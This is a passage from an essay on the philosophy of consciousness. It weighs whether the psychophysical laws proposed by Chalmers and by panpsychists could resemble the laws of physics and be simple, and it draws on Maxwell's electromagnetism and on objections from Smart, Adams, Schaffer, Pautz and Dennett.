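Cosmopsychists take the whole universe to be the basic subject of experience. They draw some encouragement from quantum mechanics, in which some properties belong to systems of particles and not to any single particle. They have to explain how one universal experience could give rise to many separate people. Bernardo Kastrup compares us to the personalities of a patient with dissociative identity disorder. Chalmers thinks this is coherent, but it would mean that each of us is the universe and is unaware of nearly all of our own experiences.

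### Laws of combination

Russellian monists may still have a use for psychophysical laws, even though on their view experience and matter are not two things. In the example of Anna and her tomato, a dualist predicts her experience from a law that connects it to some physical quantity in her brain. A panpsychist would predict it more like this.

1. *P* describes the structure of Anna's brain, including the mass and charge of every particle in it.
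2. In our world, experiences of kind *m* play the role of mass, experiences of kind *c* play the role of charge, and so on.
3. So Anna's brain consists of a certain arrangement of these simple experiences.
4. Anyone whose brain has this arrangement has an experience of red.
5. So Anna has an experience of red.

Nobody could derive line 2 from physics, because a world in which other qualities filled the same roles would look the same to physicists. A complete theory would therefore have to include these assignments, one for each basic physical property. The assignment for mass states what mass is rather than connecting it to something else, so it is not quite a linking law, but it still contains information about experience that physics does not supply. The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch has a proposal that would make the assignments less arbitrary. She argues that experiences have certain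 powers by nature. Pain, for example, makes its subject try to avoid things. If the same is true of *m*, it could not exist without behaving as mass does, and the laws of physics might follow from the nature of experience.

Line 4 is the combination problem again. Chalmers calls a version of panpsychism "constitutive" if it holds that our experiences consist in those of particles, perhaps together with their structure. Roelofs (2020) describes constitutive panpsychists as trying to treat consciousness like any other basic ingredient of nature, such as mass or charge. We don't need a special law to work out a brick's mass from what it is made of. If experience were like this, someone who fully understood *m* and *c* could work out line 4 without observing anything, and there would be no law of combination. Chalmers finds this version the most promising, but nobody has managed such a derivation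 even for a simple case.

If no derivation exists, a panpsychist could still insist that line 4 holds in every possible world, but this would be a strong necessity, which Chalmers does not let physicalists assume. Otherwise line 4 is a law of nature, and Chalmers's argument for psychophysical laws in effect applies again, with the experiences of particles added to the physical facts.

Panpsychists could answer Goff's objection by no longer drawing conclusions from what we can conceive. Lee (2025) recommends this in *Rethinking the Motivation for Russellian Panpsychism*, accepting that Goff's zombie argument is as good as the original but pointing out that similar arguments can be made against every theory of mind. Lee instead argues for panpsychism from evolution, on the grounds that physicalists cannot find a nonarbitrary point at which experience began, except perhaps the origin of life.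 Chalmers's series from people down to thermostats relies on a similar thought. But giving up arguments from conceivability would deprive Chalmers of his best-known reason for thinking that physics does not entail experience. Line 4 would also still need an explanation, as Lee acknowledges by leaving the combination problem open.

Emergent panpsychists accept that laws govern how simple experiences give rise to a single experience. Chalmers described such a law in 1996, as a fallback. Under this law, when simple experiences jointly realize an information state through their causal relations, a single experience arises that realizes the same state. He conceded that this experience would "dangle" from the information, as in ordinary property dualism. The law closely resembles his double-aspect principle and would need the same kind of restriction. An emergent panpsychist of this sort needs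 a law as demanding as the dualist's and must also believe that particles have experiences.

Chalmers counts Mørch, Seager and Gregg Rosenberg as emergent panpsychists. On Seager's view, as Goff describes it, particles cease to exist when they fuse into a larger subject. On Mørch's view, they survive but depend on the whole for their existence. Fusion avoids the puzzle of how multiple subjects could add up to one, though something must still determine when fusion happens. Goff also raises a dilemma for these philosophers. If fusion changes the particles' properties, we should expect conscious brains to obey different physical laws from other matter, and they do not seem to. If it leaves the properties unchanged, the new subject's experience should be a mere collection of tiny, separate experiences.

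Goff asks why anyone who accepts such laws should not simply be a property dualist. He answers that panpsychism is more unified, because it takes all fundamental properties to be of one kind. Taylor disagrees, arguing in *Is Panpsychism Simple?* that simplicity gives us good reason to reject panpsychism. Goff's answer has some force if we count kinds of property, but none if we count laws.

Goff's own theory is a form of cosmopsychism that explicitly includes laws. In this theory, the universe has a vastly complex experience, and under certain conditions a new subject comes into being and takes over part of it. He compares this to a witch who passes her headache to a stranger, so that the stranger feels the same pain and not a copy. Goff thinks two laws are necessary, and he illustrates them with a modified form of integrated information theory, which assigns each system an amount of integrated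 information, Φ. The first law is that a part of the universe is a subject if and only if it has more Φ than any of its parts and any larger whole that contains it. The second is that the subject takes over only those aspects of the universe's experience, within the region it occupies, that support high levels of Φ. This restriction is supposed to reduce the experience to one with the structure of Anna's.

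These are effectively psychophysical laws, since they specify which physical conditions go with which subjects and experiences. But they don't have to determine as much as a dualist's laws. A dualist needs a law to determine what seeing red is like, whereas Goff's laws only assign to subjects qualities that the universe already has. This advantage depends on the universe's experience containing the right qualities. Goff thinks it already contains Anna's experience because the structure of her experience is present in the physics of her brain, but a structure can be present without the redness.

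## Does the comparison with physics hold?

Dualists need basic laws linking brain processes to experience, and many panpsychists need something similar. Chalmers defends such laws by comparing them with those Maxwell introduced for electromagnetism. He also relies on physics to predict that the psychophysical laws will be simple. This prediction requires a much closer resemblance between psychophysical and physical laws than his defense of basic laws does.

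### Maxwell's machinery

Chalmers gives the history a single paragraph, and the real sequence of events was less tidy. Charge was already part of physics before the nineteenth century. In 1785 Charles-Augustin de Coulomb found that two small charged bodies exert a force on each other of

*F* = *kq*₁*q*₂/*r*²,

where *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the charges, *r* is the distance between them and *k* is a constant. The nineteenth-century puzzle was how one charge, magnet or current could affect another some way off. Michael Faraday thought that lines of force filled the space between them, and Maxwell tried to work out what might be going on there.

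In *On Physical Lines of Force* (1861–62), Maxwell imagined that space is full of spinning cells whose rotation makes up a magnetic field. Neighbouring cells turning the same way would rub against each other, so he put small particles between them, like the idle wheels between two gears. An electric current was a movement of these particles. He then made the cells elastic and calculated how fast a wave would travel through them. His result was within 2 per cent of the measured speed of light, and he concluded that light is a wave in the same medium. He thought it likely that something rotates in a magnetic field, though he did not think that nature really contains idle wheels.

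In *A Dynamical Theory of the Electromagnetic Field* (1865), Maxwell left out the cells of his earlier model and stated his theory in twenty equations. He still believed in a material medium, the ether, and thought the energy of the field was mechanical energy. In his *Treatise* of 1873, he remarked that infinitely many mechanisms could produce any given connection between moving parts. He took charge to be an effect of the medium's state, found where that state changes abruptly, rather than something basic.

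Other physicists took the last steps over the next thirty years. Oliver Heaviside reduced the theory to the four equations that students now learn. Heinrich Hertz, who first produced radio waves, concluded that Maxwell's theory consisted only of Maxwell's equations. In the 1890s Hendrik Lorentz treated charged particles and fields as separate ingredients, and in 1905 Einstein dropped the ether as unnecessary. Meanwhile George FitzGerald built a model of the ether from wheels and rubber bands, and around 1900 Wilhelm Wien and Max Abraham were trying to derive mechanics from electromagnetism rather than electromagnetism from mechanics.

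Chalmers is right that physicists came to accept the electromagnetic field without any machinery underneath it, but he is wrong to credit Maxwell with the decision. More important for his argument, nobody showed that the facts of electromagnetism could not follow from mechanics. If anything, there were too many possible mechanisms, and physicists lost interest because none of them helped to predict anything new. Chalmers thinks that no physical mechanism could explain experience, and that we can know this in advance. Electromagnetism is therefore a precedent for accepting new basic features, but not for accepting them on these grounds.

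Physicists no longer treat electric charge as basic. Since the 1970s they have had a theory that unites electromagnetism with the weak nuclear force, in which charge is a combination of two other quantities. This need not worry Chalmers, who allows that experience may also turn out to consist of something more basic.

### Light, heat and life

Critics of Chalmers have drawn the opposite lesson from electromagnetism, because Maxwell's theory also explained light. *Can Neurobiology Teach us Anything about Consciousness?* counts this explanation among the classical successes of reductionism, along with those of thermodynamics by statistical mechanics and of heredity by DNA. In the same few decades, physicists accepted the electromagnetic field as something new and discovered that light was nothing more than waves in it. The dispute is over whether experience is something new, as the field was,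 or can be explained in terms of something else, as light was.

In 1996 the philosopher Paul Churchland imagined a nineteenth-century thinker who argued about light as Chalmers argues about experience. This thinker says that a blind physicist could learn everything about electromagnetic waves and still not know what light is, and that we can conceive of a universe with exactly the same waves in which everything is dark. He would be wrong to conclude that light is something more than the waves, so perhaps Chalmers is wrong about experience too.

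Chalmers replies that these arguments are really about seeing. The blind physicist lacks the experience of light, and the dark universe makes sense only as one where the waves travel as usual but nobody sees anything. If Churchland's thinker meant some property of light other than its behaviour or the experience of it, he had no reason to believe that property existed. Heat is similar. It expands metals, starts fires, passes from one body to another and feels hot. Molecular motion explains all of this except the feeling. Physicists sensibly left that for later, but people who study experience cannot, because it is what they are trying to explain.

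I think this is the right answer about light and heat. Life is a harder case because Chalmers and his critics disagree about what vitalists believed. In *Facing Backwards on the Problem of Consciousness* (1996), Dennett imagines a vitalist who admits that biologists can explain growth, reproduction, metabolism and self-repair, but insists that they still have not explained life. Chalmers replies that it is no accident that this vitalist is imaginary. He says real vitalists doubted that a physical system could do these things at all, and had nothing left to argue about once biochemists showed how it could. Broad's 1925 discussion supports Chalmers, since Broad took the dispute over life to be about how living things behave.

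Patricia Churchland (1996), in *The Hornswoggle Problem*, describes a real vitalist, her high school biology teacher. He could not see how living things could come from dead molecules, and concluded that biology and chemistry would never explain it. His doubt could have been of either kind. Churchland's main objection, which does not depend on what vitalists thought, is that when we know little about a subject, our failure to imagine an explanation is a fact about us and not about the subject.

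She gives several examples of how badly people judge which problems are hard. It once seemed impossible to learn what stars are made of, since nobody could fetch a sample, but then chemists found that each heated element gives off its own pattern of light. Before 1953, many biologists expected to understand protein folding before heredity, but the discovery of DNA's structure reversed the order. A slight irregularity in Mercury's orbit looked like a minor problem that more data would resolve, but explaining it took Einstein's theory of gravity. The last example helps Chalmers as much as it hurts him, because a problem that looked easy turned out to need new basic laws.

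Chalmers denies that he argues from ignorance, since he claims that any explanation of the brain's functions would leave out consciousness. That is a different argument, but it requires confidence about the form of every future explanation. Patricia Churchland thinks neuroscience is far too young to justify that confidence. She compares the division between easy and hard problems of consciousness to the medieval division between physics below the moon and physics above it, which also looked like a difference of principle.

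Paul Churchland (2011), in *Consciousness and the Introspection of 'Qualitative Simples'*, is struck by how much Chalmers and his allies hope to establish by reflection alone. Descartes thought he could imagine himself without a body, and concluded that his body was not part of his essence. The functionalists of the 1960s started from the same everyday concepts and concluded that the essence of a mental state is its causal role. Chalmers says the mind has two sides, one for each of these views. Churchland argues that even if Chalmers has described our concepts correctly, they may not fit the mind. This is a fair objection to the comparison with Maxwell, whose successors relied on decades of experiments. It is less effective against the belief that experiences exist, because that belief comes from having them, not from analysing a concept.

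Chalmers rejects all these comparisons on the general ground that when we observe things outside us, we only ever observe their structure and what they do. Nothing we observe in this way could give rise to a hard problem, he argues. Experience is different, in his view, because we don't have to observe it from outside. If he is right, light, heat and life are poor guides to experience. But physicists also know charge only from outside, by what it does, so his reason for setting aside these unfavourable precedents is just as good a reason for setting aside charge, the favourable one.

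### Cuteness

Dennett thinks the comparison with physics works against Chalmers. He invents a theory called "cutism", which holds that some things are obviously cute and nobody can explain it, so we should add cuteness to mass, charge and space-time as a fundamental feature of the world. A cutist can even make a zombie argument by imagining somebody who functions exactly as if cute without being cute. Dennett says physicists had independent evidence for introducing their basic categories, and so did the vitalists, whose life force was meant to explain reproduction and metabolism. He thinks Chalmers has only his belief in experience, which explains nothing else.

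Chalmers treats cuteness as he treated light. Once a theory had explained what cute things look like, how they behave, and what it is like to find them cute, nobody would have any reason to believe in a further property of cuteness. He also rejects the demand for independent evidence. Experience, he argues, is one of the things a theory has to explain, not something he introduced to explain something else. He asks what independent evidence physicists have for space and time, since all the evidence for them seems to consist of facts about where and when things happen.

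Dennett says that when he looks into his own mind, he finds only functions and dispositions to perform them. Among these he includes his delight in some things and dismay at others, his inability to keep more than a few items in mind, and his tears at a vivid memory of someone's death. If we take these away, he thinks, nothing is left but a strange conviction that something is. Chalmers answers that the list omits the most obvious items, such as the felt emotion and the visual field itself. He adds an analogy of Gregg Rosenberg's. If we could take away a colour's hue, perhaps nothing noticeable would remain, but colours also have brightness and saturation. Similarly, experience might be impossible without functions and yet consist of more than functions.

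Chalmers and Dennett have not persuaded each other. In *Facing up to the hard question of consciousness* (2018), Dennett still calls the hard problem a chimera and says researchers should instead ask what happens after some content becomes conscious. His parody about cuteness works only for readers who already doubt that experience needs a separate explanation. But he is right that physicists had a different kind of reason for treating charge as basic than Chalmers has for experience. Nobody has ever been directly acquainted with charge. Physicists inferred charges and fields after people saw amber attract straw and compass needles swing near a wire. For Chalmers, experience is both what we start from and what we add to the list of basic things.

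Space and time are therefore a better precedent for him than charge, though not a perfect one. We seem to be acquainted with them before we have any theory, and physicists do not infer them from evidence that can be described without them. Yet they appear in every prediction physicists make, and Einstein changed our view of them because the change gave better predictions. Nobody could revise our view of experience for that reason if experience makes no difference to what physicists observe.

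### Motion, time and reaction

Accepting charge let physicists predict movements that they could not predict from mass alone. Two light balls hung side by side on threads swing apart when they are charged from the same source. Someone who knew only their masses would wrongly predict that they hang straight down. If she also knew the charges and the distance between the balls, she could use Coulomb's law to work out the force, and so the angle at which they come to rest. On Chalmers's view, accepting experience could not improve predictions of movement in this way, because a complete physics would already predict every movement Anna makes in front of her tomato, including those of her lips when she says "red".

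Chalmers can say that he gains a different kind of prediction, about what Anna experiences. This is a real gain if experience is real, but it comes from explaining experience, not from using experience to explain something else. Maxwell's successors could have convinced a sceptic about charge by showing her the balls, whereas a sceptic about experience already accepts everything that Chalmers could show her.

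The laws also treat time differently. One of Maxwell's equations, in modern notation, is

∂*B*/∂*t* = −∇ × *E*.

Faraday's law gives the rate at which the magnetic field *B* is changing at a point from the way the electric field *E* circulates around that point. Someone who knows the fields and charges now can use equations like this to work out the fields a moment later. The law Chalmers wants would connect a person's experience with the brain process happening at the same time. It would not describe how one experience leads to the next. If someone's experience of red fades into an afterimage, that is because their brain has changed, and the law applies to its new state.

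But not all of Maxwell's equations describe change. Another is

∇ · *E* = *ρ*/*ε*₀,

where *ρ* is the density of charge at a point, *ε*₀ is a constant, and the left-hand side measures how far the electric field spreads out from the point. This law links charge and field at a single moment, so physics has at least one basic law that connects simultaneous states. It is still weaker than what Chalmers needs. It does not determine the field, because a beam of light can cross empty space, where there is no charge at all, without breaking it. And if it holds at one moment, the remaining equations guarantee that it will hold at every other. A psychophysical law would have to fix the whole of Anna's experience at every moment, with no help from laws about how experiences develop.

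A third contrast is that influence in physics usually runs both ways. Two charges, for example, push on each other through their fields. Under Chalmers's laws, the brain determines the experience, but the experience does not affect the brain, at least if physics is causally closed. Newton's theory also had a one-way dependence, because absolute space affected the motion of matter but matter could not affect space. Einstein thought this was a defect and was pleased that general relativity removed it. In Chalmers's case the dependence runs in the opposite direction, from matter to something non-physical. Newton's physics was an excellent theory for two centuries, so a one-way dependence is not absurd, but it is unusual, and physicists have been glad to remove it when they could.

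None of this refutes Chalmers, who writes in the introduction to his book that the laws of consciousness may be "quite different in kind" from other natural laws. He argues for them on the grounds that physics does not entail experience, not that they resemble Maxwell's laws. But the more he relies on this possible difference in kind, the less he can learn about his laws from physics.

### Are all causal links equally brute?

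Mark Price, who also commented on Chalmers's work, suggested that the hard problem may be no more mysterious than ordinary causation. In his view, no explanation of why one event causes another makes the effect inevitable. However fully we describe a moving billiard ball hitting a stationary one, no contradiction would follow if the second ball stayed where it was. We have seen so many collisions that this does not strike us as mysterious. The link between brain and experience may seem mysterious only because we are not used to it.

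Chalmers accepts the analogy and thinks it supports his view. The billiard balls could have behaved differently because the basic laws of motion could have been different. If the link between brain and experience has the same kind of gap, the natural explanation is that it too depends on basic laws that could have been different. He therefore sees no reason to give up on a theory of consciousness.

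Chalmers does point out that this gap is unusual in one way. In physics the gap lies between earlier and later events, whereas this one lies between a higher level and the level beneath it, where we normally find no gap. Price's point makes the gap less mysterious, but not ordinary. A physicalist may well think that a unique exception to such a successful pattern is more likely to be our mistake than a feature of nature.

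Familiarity also explains less than Price hopes. People are about as used to the link between injury and pain as they are to anything, yet those who feel the hard problem feel it about pain too. They lack a general law from which the link would follow. Physicists have such laws for collisions, and it is hard to know how puzzling consciousness would seem to someone who had grown up with similar laws for it.

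### From brute laws to simple laws

The comparison with physics does show that a law can be acceptable without a deeper explanation, so our inability to say why a psychophysical law holds is not an objection to it. This conclusion holds despite the differences in form, because it does not require experience to closely resemble charge. A critic of such laws has to argue either that experience does not need them, as physicalists do, or that these particular laws are objectionable for some other reason.

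Chalmers infers from the simplicity of physical laws that psychophysical laws are simple too. But the laws he draws on all belong to theories that predict how things move and change, and they all relate quantities that physicists measure by their effects. A psychophysical law would have neither feature. The simplicity of the known laws is therefore some evidence that the next law of physics will be simple, but much weaker evidence that a psychophysical law will be.

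There is even a reason to expect that psychophysical laws will not be simple. Physicists made their laws simple partly by leaving things out. In 1623 Galileo argued that tastes, smells and colours belong to the person who perceives them, and that a description of nature outside us needs only size, shape, number and motion. This worked very well for the study of motion, because an apple's taste does not affect how it falls. A theory of experience has to include the qualities that Galileo left out, and the success of physics without them is no evidence that they obey simple laws.

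Maxwell's twenty equations did not look simple, and Heaviside reduced them to four only twenty years later, using a new notation. If researchers ever find psychophysical laws, the first versions may be just as clumsy, which would not rule out simpler laws behind them. But Heaviside was simplifying equations that already worked. Since Chalmers has no such equations, he needs an argument from the nature of experience and of the brain to show that simple ones exist.

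## Could the laws be simple?

Several philosophers have concluded that simple laws could not connect the brain to experience. Some think the physical side of such a law would be too complicated, and others think experiences are too varied for any formula to cover. If they are right, there could still be basic psychophysical laws, as Chalmers proposes, but there would be a great many of them, and by his own standard they would explain very little.

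### Billions of neurons

J. J. C. Smart (1959) raised the objection in *Sensations and brain processes*, long before *The Conscious Mind* appeared, and he had already heard the comparison with electromagnetism. He agreed that physicists would probably discover basic laws of new kinds, but he expected these to relate simple things, such as whatever particles physicists believed in by then. A basic law for pain would involve billions of neurons and far more particles, arranged in a complicated way. Smart said such laws had a queer "smell" and that he could not believe in them.

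Smart also objected to the number of irreducible laws dualism would need. The Victorian naturalist Philip Gosse held that God had created the earth a few thousand years ago, complete with fossils and eroded cliffs. No observation could refute this, but it makes the shape of every pterodactyl bone a separate brute fact, whereas an evolutionary biologist can explain it by the animal's ancestry. Smart thought a dualist with many irreducible laws was in much the same position as Gosse.

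A dualist might answer one of these objections but not the other. A single law about billions of neurons would not resemble Gosse's theory, but it would still relate a sensation to something very complicated. A million laws about single particles would avoid that complexity but would resemble Gosse's theory.

Pautz answers Chalmers's remark about T-shirts by saying that a dualist is "going to need a bigger T-shirt". One of his reasons is that terms such as "neural pattern" do not belong to the language of basic physics, so a basic law would have to describe the pattern particle by particle. In *Why I am not a dualist* (2021), the philosopher Karen Bennett argues that dualism can be taken seriously only if dualists reduce the "teeming mess" of correlations to a few basic properties and laws. She finds it odd that dualists rule out any empirical discovery of a physicalist explanation, yet expect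 empirical research to reveal these few laws. Chalmers can reply that he has an argument against the possibility of discovering a physicalist explanation, but knows of none against discovering simple laws. Whether there is an argument against discovering them depends on what a simple law would look like.

### A table and a formula

Suppose researchers record activity in a patch of the somatosensory cortex, which receives signals from the skin, while people rate their pain from 0 to 10. The results might look like this, with invented numbers.

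| Firing rate (spikes per second) | Pain |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 |
| 20 | 2 |
| … | … |
| 60 | 10 |

Read as a law, the table has eleven clauses, one for each pairing of a brain state with an experience. It implies nothing about a rate of 32. If *R* is the firing rate and *I* the intensity of the pain, the formula

*I* = (*R* − 10)/5

replaces all eleven clauses and predicts a pain of 4.4 at a rate of 32. It also takes a risk that the table does not. If people reported a pain of 7 at that rate, the formula would be wrong, whereas anyone keeping a table could just add a row.

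Pautz gives two sample principles in *How Is (Constitutive) Primitive Russellian Monism Better Than Dualism?* One connects firing rates with pain, and the other concerns colour. Researchers can arrange the states of the visual area V4 in a space, with similar states close together, and do the same for colours. The colour principle maps one space onto the other, preserving the distances. By common estimates people can distinguish more than a million colours, so a table listing each match separately would need over a million clauses, while the mapping might take a few lines.

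But both principles leave something out. The pain formula would work equally well if *I* were the loudness of a tone or the sourness of a lemon, so the law needs another clause to make it a law about pain. With colour, the gap is easiest to see for hue alone. Put the hues on a circle, with red at 0°, yellow at 90°, green at 180° and blue at 270°, and suppose that the brain states form a matching circle. If *θ* is the position of a brain state, then any mapping of the form

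hue = *θ* + *c*

preserves all the distances, whatever the constant *c* is. If *c* is 0°, the brain state at 0° comes with red, and if *c* is 180°, the same state comes with green.

Real colours are less symmetrical than a circle. The strongest yellow is much lighter than the strongest blue, so there are fewer ways to map brain states onto colours while preserving every similarity, perhaps only one. But even a single possible mapping would determine which colour goes with which state only if we already knew that the states go with colours. Musical notes also form a circle, because notes an octave apart sound alike. A law that only mapped circles onto circles would not determine whether a circle of brain states came with hues or with notes.

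A defender of structure could point out that notes get higher with each turn of the circle, like steps on a spiral staircase, while hues only return to where they started. Perhaps no two kinds of experience have exactly the same structure once we include everything. Even so, the law would have to pair each structure with a quality, and nothing in the geometry of a spiral determines how notes sound.

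### Anise and blue

The American philosopher Robert Adams had built a general argument on this gap. In *Flavors, Colors, and God*, Adams (1987) asks why red things look the way they do and not the way yellow things do. Suppose a brain state *R* causes the experience of red and *Y* causes the experience of yellow. A law that explained these two facts would have to be more general than they are, so it could not mention *R*, *Y* or any particular colour. Adams thinks it would have this form:

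if *F*(*p*) = *S*(*q*), then *p* causes *q*.

Here *p* is a physical state and *q* is an experience. The function *F* assigns a number, or a list of numbers, to each physical state, and *S* does the same for experiences. The law pairs states and experiences that have the same number.

Adams also requires that *F* and *S* not be invented just to fit the known pairings, and that one can work out an experience's number without knowing which brain state goes with it. Otherwise one could give each experience the number of its brain state, and the "law" would only repeat the correlations.

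As a first try, Adams lets *F* be voltage. Every electrical discharge in the universe would then come with an experience, and we might be able to make a spark plug see yellow by adjusting its voltage. He is willing to suppose that someone could find a better *F*, one that is zero outside nervous systems. He thinks *S* is the fatal difficulty. Pitches and hues have a natural order, but the flavours of chocolate, anise and hazelnut do not seem to. Even if each sense had its own scale, a single law would need one scale for all of them, and Adams is sure that there is none. On such a scale, the taste of anise might come between blue and the smell of rotten eggs.

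One could try to avoid this by giving each experience a list of numbers, the first of which identifies the sense (1 for sight, 2 for smell and so on). But these labels would be arbitrary, and Adams would say, rightly it seems, that someone had invented them to fit the pairings. Still, a law with a few arbitrary labels is far shorter than a table with a million rows. His argument casts doubt on whether a psychophysical law could explain every pairing, but it does not show that every pairing needs its own law.

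Fewer labels might be needed if complex experiences consisted of simpler ones. Adams mentions evidence that the experience of orange is made up of red and yellow, but he points out that red and yellow seem to have no parts. An experience that seems simple may still have parts, though, just as a listener may hear a chord as a single quality until she learns to pick out the notes. But finding hidden parts in red would help only a little unless the taste of anise had some of the same parts.

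### An argument for God

Adams uses the failure of scientific explanation to argue for theism. He recognizes two kinds of explanation, by laws of nature and by the intentions of an agent. If no law can explain why brain states go with the experiences they do, and it is implausible that nothing explains it, then an agent must have arranged it. An agent with enough knowledge and power to do this would more or less have to be God. Adams presents this as one consideration among others, not a proof.

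The British philosopher Richard Swinburne makes a similar argument in *The argument from souls to God* (2015). He thinks that the causal connections between minds and brains require an enormous number of separate psychophysical laws, which would be very improbable unless God had made them. Swinburne also believes that people are essentially souls, whereas Adams's argument depends only on nonphysical qualities.

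Theism may not make anything simpler. If God chose each pairing for no reason, unexplained choices have replaced unexplained laws. If he had reasons, they would have to account for the details. Descartes thought God gave us the sensations that best preserve the body, which might explain why injuries hurt. But people whose experiences of red and green were swapped would pick ripe tomatoes just as well, so his view does not explain why red looks the way it does.

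Like Swinburne, Smart believes there would have to be many laws, but he concludes that sensations are brain processes and that there are no such laws. A dualist could also accept that there are many laws without drawing a further conclusion. This would be consistent, but it would give up the simple theory that Chalmers hopes for.

### What goes on the physical side?

Schaffer (2020), in *Naturalistic Dualism and the Problem of the Physical Correlate*, argues that even a single psychophysical law is problematic. One supposed law is that anything whose C-fibres are firing is in pain. Schaffer objects to "C-fibres are firing" rather than to "pain", since objecting to "pain" would beg the question against dualists. The physical property in such a law must be basic enough to appear in a fundamental law, and it must correlate with human experiences, which the law has to explain. He goes through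 the candidates and argues that none meets both conditions.

A neural property accompanies human experience but is not basic. Schaffer compares it to measurement in quantum mechanics. In John von Neumann's version, a system's wave function changes smoothly until someone measures the system, and then collapses. The physicist John Bell objected that "measurement" has no place in a basic law, and many physicists and philosophers now agree. Schaffer thinks the same objection would apply to a law by which the wave function collapsed whenever a visual cortex became active.

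A dualist could replace "C-fibres are firing" with a list of all the arrangements of particles that amount to C-fibre firing, joined by "or". The list would use only the language of physics, but it would be immense, and physics would provide no reason for grouping those arrangements together. Or she could propose a separate law for each arrangement. Each law would then have an acceptable input, but there would be a vast number of laws, and it would be a coincidence that they all had pain as their output.

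The dualist could instead choose a property that really is basic, such as charge. A law that anything with one unit of negative charge feels pain would be simple, but it would be about electrons and imply nothing about people. She would need further laws for how the pains of electrons combine into the pains of people, and Schaffer expects the same difficulty to arise for those laws.

Pautz agrees that dualism is complicated but doubts Schaffer's first condition. He imagines a world with a basic law that annihilates any system as soon as it reaches a certain level of complex organization. This seems possible, so Pautz concludes that Schaffer can only mean that our world happens to have no such laws. He knows of no specific evidence for that, only Smart's general presumption in favour of a simple and uniform nature. The basic laws that physicists accept provide a little more evidence, because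 they don't involve properties like complex organization, but laws of motion are a weak guide to laws of experience.

Schaffer allows some exceptions. He and Michael Hicks have argued that a basic law may include a derived quantity if the quantity has a precise definition and makes the theory better. In Newton's *F* = *ma*, for example, acceleration is the rate at which velocity changes, and *F* is the sum of the separate forces on a body. So a basic law can include a property that isn't basic, as long as one can define it briefly in basic terms. Nobody could define C-fibre firing that way, but some other property of brains might have such a definition.

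### Simple laws with complicated results

Chalmers expects simpler laws beneath any that mention complex organization, so he would not be surprised that C-fibre firing makes a poor input to a psychophysical law. Many complicated regularities follow from simple laws. In John Conway's Game of Life, each square of a grid is either live or dead. A dead square with exactly three live neighbours becomes live, a live square with two or three live neighbours stays live, and every other square is dead at the next step. Under these rules, a shape of five live squares called the glider moves one square diagonally every four steps. Someone who saw only the larger shapes might write a long list of rules for their collisions without suspecting that a few simple rules produce them all.

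For the same reason, messy regularities in psychology do not rule out simple basic laws. McGinn, in *Are There Psychophysical Laws?*, argues that no strict law connects a stimulus with what someone perceives or believes, because too many other factors intervene. He compares this to the way the sea's temperature affects sharks through plankton, sardines and tuna. No strict law relates the temperature to the number of sharks, but the sharks and the plankton consist of particles that obey simple laws. McGinn's cases also start with a stimulus or end with an action, so they leave open whether a strict law connects the brain state in between with an experience.

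The Game of Life is a less helpful example when it comes to experience. A glider consists of live squares, so a full description of the squares already includes the glider. On Chalmers's view, a full description of the brain does not include the experience of red, so a law has to introduce it. Pautz doubts that a few general principles could entail all the specific ones about V4 and pain. He points out that nobody has sketched such a derivation, and until someone does, he thinks the idea is no more plausible than deriving the laws of physics from the axioms of arithmetic. The comparison is a little unfair, because Chalmers's laws would at least be about experience, whereas the axioms of arithmetic are not about matter at all.

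Chalmers proposed information as the input to the psychophysical laws because it is simple and because a brain and its silicon duplicate share it. Schaffer replies that the input would still be complex. Even if physics is ultimately about information, as Wheeler suggested, its basic properties would be those of single bits, while a human experience corresponds to an intricate pattern of very many bits. He raises the same objection to the quantities in integrated information theory.

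This reply seems too strict. Newton's law of gravitation is simple even though it gives the pull on a star from a hundred billion other stars in any arrangement, because one short rule is enough to work out each pull and add them together. A psychophysical law could likewise cover very complicated patterns and still be simple, if a short rule linked any pattern to an experience. The same point weakens Smart's objection about billions of neurons, because a law's simplicity depends on the length of the rule rather than the size of the pattern.

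However, gravitation has a short rule because each star makes its own separate contribution. Nobody knows of a similar rule for adding up the contributions of neurons or bits to an experience. Entropy is a closer comparison, and a less encouraging one for Chalmers. Like information, it is an abstract quantity that very different things can have, and it has a short definition,

*S* = *k* log *W*,

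where *W* is the number of microscopic arrangements compatible with a system's overall state and *k* is a constant. But the law that entropy tends to increase turned out to be nonbasic.

### Short in which language?

Anyone can shorten a theory by inventing words for it. If "glim" means "have whichever experiences actually go with one's physical state", then "everything glims" is a complete but useless psychophysical theory in two words. To exclude such tricks, David Lewis required basic laws to be only about basic properties, and Pautz measures a theory's complexity by its length in a fundamental language.

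Physicists also use notation to save space. The main equation of the Standard Model, the best current theory of particles, takes up only a few lines when printed on T-shirts. Written out in full, it fills about a page and contains at least nineteen constants that physicists have to measure because they cannot derive them.

Whether psychophysical laws are short depends on which terms a dualist may use to state them. Pautz assumes that a dualist has to describe brain states particle by particle on the physical side of a law. But he lets physicalists define mental states using general terms from logic, mathematics and the theory of causation. If a dualist may use the same terms, she can describe a pattern of causes and effects without listing every arrangement of particles that has it, and the physical side might then be fairly short.

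The experience side is harder to shorten, because each basic quality needs a separate word. If every sense had only a few basic qualities, the psychophysical laws might need several dozen unexplained pairings, which is not vastly more than the number of constants in the Standard Model. Colour gives some reason for hope, since it has only three dimensions, but smell gives much less. People have three kinds of cone cell in the eye but about 400 kinds of smell receptor, and Pautz doubts that smells have a single correct arrangement. If hundreds of smells each needed a separate clause, the psychophysical laws would be far less simple than the laws of physics.

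### Do the rivals need a list as well?

Dualists can also question how much simplicity matters. The philosopher Brie Gertler points out that it helps us choose only between theories that fit the data equally well, and dualists claim that physicalists leave some of the data out. She adds in *Dualism* that nobody has shown simpler theories to be more likely to be true. Appealing to the success of simple theories in science would assume what it is supposed to prove, because we take that success as a sign of truth on the grounds that truth is the simplest explanation for it.

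Chalmers can use Gertler's first point, but accepting the second would undermine too much of his argument. He relies on simplicity to reject laws that require an extra X-factor, such as being made of living cells, and to support his claim that psychophysical laws explain experience rather than merely list correlations. If simplicity is no guide to truth, he has no reason to expect laws that fit on a T-shirt rather than a list of a million.

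Physicalists may have a list of their own. David Lewis objected to Adams that if experiences are brain states, there seem to be no correlations to explain. Adams (1995) replies in *Qualia* that the question then becomes why a certain brain state seems like this to the person in it. He describes going to see Warner Sallman's painting *Head of Christ*, mainly out of curiosity about what it looked like. He knew it from reproductions and did not much like it. Lewis could agree that seeing the painting gave Adams new abilities, such as imagining it. Adams insists that he mostly wanted to know what the experience itself was like, and that Lewis's physicalism leaves no room for this knowledge.

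Even if Lewis is right, a physicalist who cannot derive her identities from physics needs a list of them just as long as the dualist's list of laws. She has an advantage only if identities, unlike laws, add nothing to a theory's complexity.

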